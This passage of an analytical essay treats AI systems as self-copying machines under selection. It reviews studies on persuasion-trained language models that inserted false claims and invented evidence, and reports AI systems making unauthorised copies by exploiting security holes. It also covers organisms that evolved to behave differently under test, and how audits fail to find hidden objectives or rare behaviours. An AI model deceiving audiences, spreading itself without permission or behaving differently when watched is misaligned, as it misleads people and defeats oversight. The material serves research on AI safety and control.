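A reward of this kind also selects only for what the system measures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some evolved into a heavy head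 on a long thin pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. Both scores were exact, but neither measured jumping, whereas the records in Ely and Szentes's economy measure the right thing inexactly.

### Removing fast copiers by testing them

Another anecdote is closer to the problem of self-promoting machines. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, he eliminated it.

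Copying speeds stayed constant at first but later rose, because the organisms had come to behave differently under test than in their normal environment. Ofria made the test more like normal conditions, which helped but did not stop the rise. He finally stopped it by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria tested every mutant and could destroy any that failed, which buyers in a market cannot do. But he tested the mutants away from where they normally copied themselves, whereas the records in Ely and Szentes's model come from a machine's actual copying. Their model is too optimistic about inspection in this respect.

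The method that worked also used records of actual copying, and it followed families instead of judging each organism separately. Pooling relatives' records would help buyers in the machine economy for a similar reason.

The anecdote includes no figures, and Lehman and colleagues chose their collection from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising. The anecdote shows that organisms can evolve to defeat a test without intending to, but not how often this happens.

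### Agents that sold tokens to pay for computing

Avida's programs get their energy from a researcher, whereas the AI agents in Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, had to get theirs from the public. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for its first few months. They analysed 17,214 social media posts by the original agent, examined transactions on the blockchain (a public ledger) and interviewed two of the developers.

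Each agent was a program built on a language model. It issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose value depends mainly on attention, and advertised the coin on the social network X. The money it raised this way paid for its computing. If its tokens reached a total market value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how often they posted. An agent that didn't reach the threshold within a set time, for example 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

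The founder and its descendants numbered 14 agents over five generations:

| Generation | Agents | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Hu and Rong don't report how many agents became parents, but if each child had one parent, the number must be between four and eight. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a rule that gave each successful parent two children. The developers must have changed this rule or applied it loosely, since two agents had six children between them. By May 2025 all 13 of the founder's descendants had stopped running. The founder was still running, and its tokens were worth $1.1 million, more than twice the threshold.

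### What decided which agents survived

Traders could see an agent's posts, token price and transactions, but they could not watch the program at work, because it ran in a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the hardware's owner. This may not have mattered much. The second generation consisted of two agents, Adam and Eve, with identical code. Speculators put large sums into both tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had time to show what it could do.

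Other traders, known as snipers, watched the public wallets that paid for new launches. When an agent launched a token, they bought the first supply before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out an entire early generation of agents this way. Visibility therefore hurt these agents, because it let snipers see which launches to target.

Hu and Rong conclude that waves of public excitement affected the agents' success more than anything in their original design did. This makes Spore.fun a weak test of selection, because a trait can spread through selection only if offspring inherit it and it affects how many copies an agent leaves. Adam and Eve soon expressed opposite views on whether people should help design their children, but the difference came from their separate experiences on X, which each agent stored in its memory.

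People also steered the experiment far more than its slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests. Holders of a parent's tokens voted on its children's characteristics. When snipers attacked, the developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one least affected. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers replaced the patch with a system that tried out launches and published a token's address only if early purchases looked genuine. Tong turned the disagreement between Adam and Eve into separate rules for their descendants. Trolls got an agent to repeat an insult by repeatedly sending it the same phrase. The developers could shut down any agent, and X limited how much each account could post.

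Spore.fun bears mostly on the theory of firms and investors that grow from their own earnings. Its agents resembled Vallier's strategic replicators in paying for their own computing, but a fixed rule decided when they could reproduce. The value of a meme coin, like that of a self-promoting machine that buyers can recognise, depends on what buyers expect others to pay later. The agents stopped multiplying when traders stopped paying. The agents had promoted themselves openly from the start, so discovering this was not why the traders stopped.

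*OpenLife* (2026) describes later autonomous agents that met similar obstacles. They found that ways of earning money were blocked, and their mass posting drew little response. They began to write things that only they could write and to build relationships with particular readers. One exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, and the community warned the rest. Selection could not have produced these changes, because they happened within the agents' own lifetimes.

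### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied selection to messages instead of agents. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

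For each source, a model wrote competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played an audience of 20 people and chose between the messages. Each person had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method taught the writing model to produce messages like the winners, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new sources per task.

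The audience saw only the finished messages, while a separate model, GPT-4o, checked them against the sources. In the table, the gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50 per cent, in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for training on winners alone and the second for training on winners and comments.

| Task | Model | Gain | Fault | Messages with the fault before training | After training |
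|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| | | | Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| | | | Populist language | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
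| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

Most faults became more common. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. In another case, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and won almost no additional customers.

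The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more regular than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's changes in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method.

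The percentage increases also make the faults look larger because the faults were rare to begin with. A 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. Llama's pitches won about 59 more contests per 1,000 than an even split. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, deception would explain only three of those 59 wins. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, but by the same calculation, more than half of the gain there had other causes. Unless the checking model missed most of the faults, the models must have won mainly by writing more appealing messages.

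The checks were narrow. Disinformation meant any figure that was not in the source, so a false statement without a number didn't count. The check for encouraging unsafe acts missed four of ten messages that people judged harmful. El and Zou ran each check three times, which shows how consistent the checking model was but not whether a second round of training would have the same effect.

A repeat of the experiment used a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation again increased, by an average of 18 per cent, as did populist language, by an average of 19 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose by 77 per cent in one of the four combinations of model and training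 method and fell in the other three.

Real people also preferred the trained model's writing, choosing Llama's new sales pitches over the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats the choices as independent even though they came from 38 people judging 49 products. These people did not go on to use the products either, so they could not discover a false claim and avoid the seller next time.

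This experiment is relevant to the case in which buyers cannot tell machines apart. In that case, however, an invader spreads because it has a higher copying target, while most of the faults in this experiment seem to have come with a more persuasive style. To find out how much the audience's ignorance mattered, El and Zou would have had to also train the models on the choices of a second audience that was shown the sources. They suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish invented claims.

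### Whether false claims win

The closest later experiment gives stronger evidence that they can. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A language model acting as prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it shifted the juror's belief.

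When the juror started at a 10 per cent probability of conviction, training increased the average shift in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. Invented claims in these trials rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models made fewer false claims to a juror who started at 50 per cent, so being hard to persuade did not protect the juror from being misled.

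Wei and colleagues also compared 8,800 sets of arguments, controlling for differences in case, model and instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and invented evidence were among the tactics most closely associated with success, although honest logical arguments were also associated with it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that falsehood can help a model win as well as accompany a persuasive style. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so asking a model whether it had told the truth would not have been a reliable check.

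Other experiments from 2026 mostly support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained to get the best deal for themselves became better bargainers and less honest without any reward for deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training in a business's interest raised one model's rate of deception only from 21 per cent to between 23 and 25 per cent. The paper treats this increase as a sign of the effect's direction, not as confirmation that its results replicate in another model.

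Models also mislead each other without any such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and exchanged 2,583 emails, of which 12.6 per cent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. More capable models were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails, and misleading emails became less common the longer the businesses ran. An experiment that finds deception after training therefore needs to compare it with the amount before training, as El and Zou did.

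Harmful behaviour does not always raise earnings. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post in a simulated market. When the models had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average, but six of the ten earned a lower return than they did without this requirement. GPT-5.1 raised its share of harmful choices from 39 to 61 per cent, while its return fell by more than four fifths. In tournaments, agents that made fewer harmful choices finished higher. Selection by earnings would have favoured these agents, so the threat of removal can make models more harmful even where selection favours less harmful ones.

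In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), thirty merchants compete over several rounds, and a merchant that invents claims never loses any reputation unless complaints carry a penalty. Wei and colleagues likewise got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by giving the prosecutor guidance on acceptable tactics, training it on a few honest examples and reducing its reward when it used dishonest tactics. Training it to detect invented claims did not reliably make it more honest. The penalties worked where a judge could compare every claim with a complete list of the evidence, which buyers in an ordinary market rarely have.

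## AI systems in 2026 as self-copying machines

Researchers set up the competition in these experiments and chose what to reward. Ely and Szentes's economy does not require this, but it does require machines that build machines, pass on their programs, compete for scarce electricity and face buyers who cannot see exactly what each program does. AI systems in 2026 meet some of these conditions much better than others.

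### AI's share of the work of building AI

Running another copy of a language model takes only its file and some spare chips. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. But OpenAI chose that number, whereas a self-copying machine's program includes its copying target. People also manufacture and buy the chips that language models run on, so people still control the supply of hardware.

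The development of new AI models is closer to Ely and Szentes's looser reading of replication, in which automated production helps spread the AI behind it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

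Anthropic produced both figures about itself and used its own models to rate who led the work. People still supervise that work and set its goals. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people set its research priorities.

A language model that wrote all of its successor's code would still not be self-promoting if people decided whether to train the successor and how many copies to run. Selection depends on whether the model's behaviour affects how widely people use it and its descendants. Suppose developers ask a coding assistant which of two equally good language models to build into a product, and it recommends its own family 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The family gets 2 per cent more recommendations than it would from a neutral assistant, although nobody intended this. Anthropic's figures don't measure this kind of effect.

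In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite two experiments on more literal self-copying. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, AI systems exploited security holes in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. A copy on a hijacked computer uses electricity without paying for it, like the machines that share a common supply, so a market price for electricity would not stop it from spreading.

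### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Ely and Szentes's machines install exact copies of their programs, whereas companies train each new language model afresh. But the training data often includes text written by earlier models, and this text can pass on traits. To demonstrate this in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was based on, to produce similar sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the teacher's sequences contained only numbers.

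Harmful traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher model that had become broadly malicious after training on code with security holes. They deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

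The transfer usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A theorem in the paper helps explain why. If the two start from the same internal settings, one small enough training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect is also fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

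Language models partially inherit traits from other models, mainly within the same family. Partial inheritance slows selection but does not stop it. If a company picks teachers that are 10 points above average on some trait, and students inherit 30 per cent of the difference, the average rises by 3 points per generation. Checking that copies are exact would not help, because a student's file is meant to differ from its teacher's.

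Agents can also inherit instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, twenty agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. In every round, they all tried to solve the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for answering. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1 unit. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten from those of the five most profitable agents.

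| | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that worked through the problem used more tokens. The rise under random replacement could be due to chance, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful, so selection probably had to overcome this tendency. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the agents left at the end descended from one founder. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, but it shows how a market that charges for computing, and where no one checks the product, can select for a worse product.

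Selection among random variants can be slow, as it often is in the machine economy. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares it with two alternatives. In the first, descendants inherit what their ancestors learned. In the second, the system also generates and tests its own variants. When learning is effective, the first is faster than selection among random variants, and the second is faster still. The times calculated for the machine economy could therefore be much too long for systems that search for improvements, especially if they choose between variants with a flawed test. The paper suggests limiting the scale of such searches and restricting the use of unverified improvements.

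### How well auditors find hidden objectives

Researchers have tested how much an inspection can reveal by planting objectives in language models and asking others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal settings and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model as a customer would, did not.

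Most buyers are in the fourth team's position. *An Economy of AI Agents* calls the most advanced models "doubly-inscrutable", because nobody fully understands how they work and the companies that build them keep the training data and methods secret.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the investigation to an AI agent. A single attempt succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Pooling many attempts raised this to 42 per cent, which is about the chance that just four independent attempts would include at least one success. The agent therefore probably tended to miss the same clues each time, or could not tell which of its findings was right.

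*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalties. Auditing agents did better on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than on those that had learned it from examples. The behaviour was harder to find in models that had also been trained not to confess to it.

These experiments varied what the auditors could see and how the models had learned their behaviour. They did not measure how the chance of detection changes as the behaviour becomes rarer or weaker, which Theorem 3 depends on. We can calculate this for two simple cases. In the first, the model does something unmistakable once an auditor sees it, such as planting a security hole. In the second, the model slightly favours one of two equally good answers, so no single answer is suspicious. The table shows how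 many tests give an 80 per cent chance of detection. In the second case, the number assumes that auditors wrongly flag one in twenty neutral models.

| Frequency of the unmistakable act | Tests needed | Size of the lean | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of jobs | 16 | 60% instead of 50% | 150 |
| 1% of jobs | 160 | 51% instead of 50% | 15,500 |
| 0.1% of jobs | 1,600 | 50.1% instead of 50% | 1.5 million |

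Even light testing can hold back unmistakable acts. Suppose a model commits one in a fraction r of its jobs and gains a fraction r in copies as a result. If auditors check one job by each copy, and people delete every copy they catch, its growth factor is

(1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r²

which is below 1 however small r is. The risk of exposure keeps pace with the gain, as it does with random program checks. A small enough lean is almost free of risk, like a small excess of copies under the noisy records of Theorem 3.

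Both calculations assume that auditors know what to look for, which was the hard part for Marks's teams. They also assume that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, but Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently when tested. Müller and colleagues expect people to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If an unmistakable failure occurs once in a million jobs, auditors would need about 1.6 million tests for an 80 per cent chance of finding it.

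### Electricity and the cost of chips

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. AI accounts for only part of these totals. Homes, factories and other users pay for nearly all the electricity that data centres don't use, so machines that made nothing for people could not get it for free, whereas in the machines-only outcome they do.

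In the running example, a firm spends as much on electricity as on its machine. AI companies spend far more on hardware than on electricity. A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, which costs about 700 million dollars at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average price American industry paid in 2024. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, estimated in August 2025 that a data centre of this size costs 50 to 60 billion dollars to build. Spread over five years, that is 10 to 12 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 6 per cent of the combined cost.

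This weakens the main protection in Ely and Szentes's transparent case, where an owner switches off a machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for its electricity. Ignoring other running costs, a data centre that was expected to break even would have to lose about 94 per cent of its revenue before its owner saved money by switching it off. However, the owner can also load a better program onto the same chips, which people in Ely and Szentes's economy cannot do. An owner who notices that a program disappoints its users, and who has a better one, can therefore replace it even when electricity is cheap.

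Data centres compete with other users for power. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price it pays rose from about 29 dollars per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about 270 for 2025–26 and 329 for 2026–27, partly because of expected demand from data centres.

These prices and the investment in data centres are not evidence of self-promoting machines, because firms also bid up the price of electricity when they expect people to pay for what it produces. In the running example with free scrapping, a takeover by self-promoting machines even lowers the price of electricity, because a firm has less left to sell after making the copies.

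### Who does the selecting

Most of the published dispute is about whether people or blind competition will select AI systems. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that don't will lose to their rivals. He also expects them to be tempted to loosen the AI's constraints, because a system instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught. He argues that over many generations such pressures favour AI that deceives people, gains power and preserves itself.

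*The Selfish Machine* treats natural selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The more intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and the less reason there is to expect selfishness. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. According to an article on Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding.

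*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive. It identifies flattery as the danger, since a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a user's delusions. This example also shows a limit of domestication, because users can select a chatbot that harms them.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in the journal PNAS that "evolvable AI" might soon emerge. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They consider even breeding risky. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that animal breeders chose traits that did not affect human control, while AI developers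 select for intelligence, which could help a system escape. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They therefore want complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction.

Boudry's May 2026 reply in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, argues that AI is further from this danger than they suggest. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a fuller version of the argument. Chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own coding agents, keeps the agents that do well on tests chosen by people. Müller and colleagues had objected that users, hobbyists and criminals all select AI for different traits, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different preferences also bred crops without a central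 plan, and that if some people select AI for addictiveness or attack, the harm comes from human intentions.

He is right that having many selectors is different from having none. But in Ely and Szentes's economy people own, buy and power every machine, no machine goes feral, and self-promoting machines still take over if buyers cannot recognise them. Human selection protects people only from traits they can see or measure. For example, Spencer Barrett's *Crop Mimicry in Weeds* (1983) describes a barnyard grass that came to resemble rice because people weeding by hand pulled out the plants that looked different. Similarly, the experimenters in the token market set the payments but did not ask for wrong answers.

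Boudry thinks deception by current language models is mostly an imitation of human writing, and adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. This is often true of a single conversation, but companies also train models on people's reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training models on an audience's choices usually made false claims more common, without requiring any drive to deceive.

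He concedes that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that dog breeders judged dogs that way for millennia without knowing any genetics. This reply works for aggression in dogs, which is hard to miss, but less well for a bias that takes 15,500 tests to detect.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry thinks some self-replicating AI will probably escape human control eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down the rest. Müller and colleagues want immediate regulation because the worst outcomes could be irreversible. Boudry objects that similar caution about nuclear energy and vaccines has led to deaths, but he accepts that truly catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment. Open Forum's *The evolution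 of AI* (2026), an outside commentary, accepts that current AI meets the minimal conditions for evolution but finds no evidence yet of a transition as important as the origin of multicellular life.

### What regulators and economists still need

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to make the question measurable. They would examine an AI model together with the software around it, and ask whether the combination can

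- start new copies of itself
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code
- produce variants
- face selection, for example by a market or a benchmark
- act on its environment, for example by renting computing power.

An ordinary language model that lacks most of these abilities might gain them when a customer connects it to other software. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, including prompts, memories and merged models. Buyers could use these records to pool evidence from related systems.

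The records would have to be reliable, however. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that agents might be able to erase or falsify them. It cites a theoretical study by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, but can sometimes survive among players with shorter lives. The chapter also leaves open how long a bad record should count against an agent and whether agents should be able to trade their reputations.

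Economists have also done little to model which kinds of AI agents competition will produce. Hadfield and Koh point out that the value of an agent to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. Some agents might work best with agents of the same kind, and a seller might profit from agents that help their owners jointly keep prices high. In Ely and Szentes's model economy, by contrast, other people's machines affect a firm only through prices.

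This could change which agents survive. Suppose the usual agent is worth 1 to each buyer, while a new one is worth 0.9 plus 0.2 times its share of the market, because it works better with copies of itself. When the new agent is rare, buyers prefer the usual one, so the usual agent is evolutionarily stable. But if a company gave the new agent away until more than half the buyers had it, the rest would want to switch too. A theory of this market would have to include sellers who can afford such a giveaway, as well as copying errors that start with a single machine.
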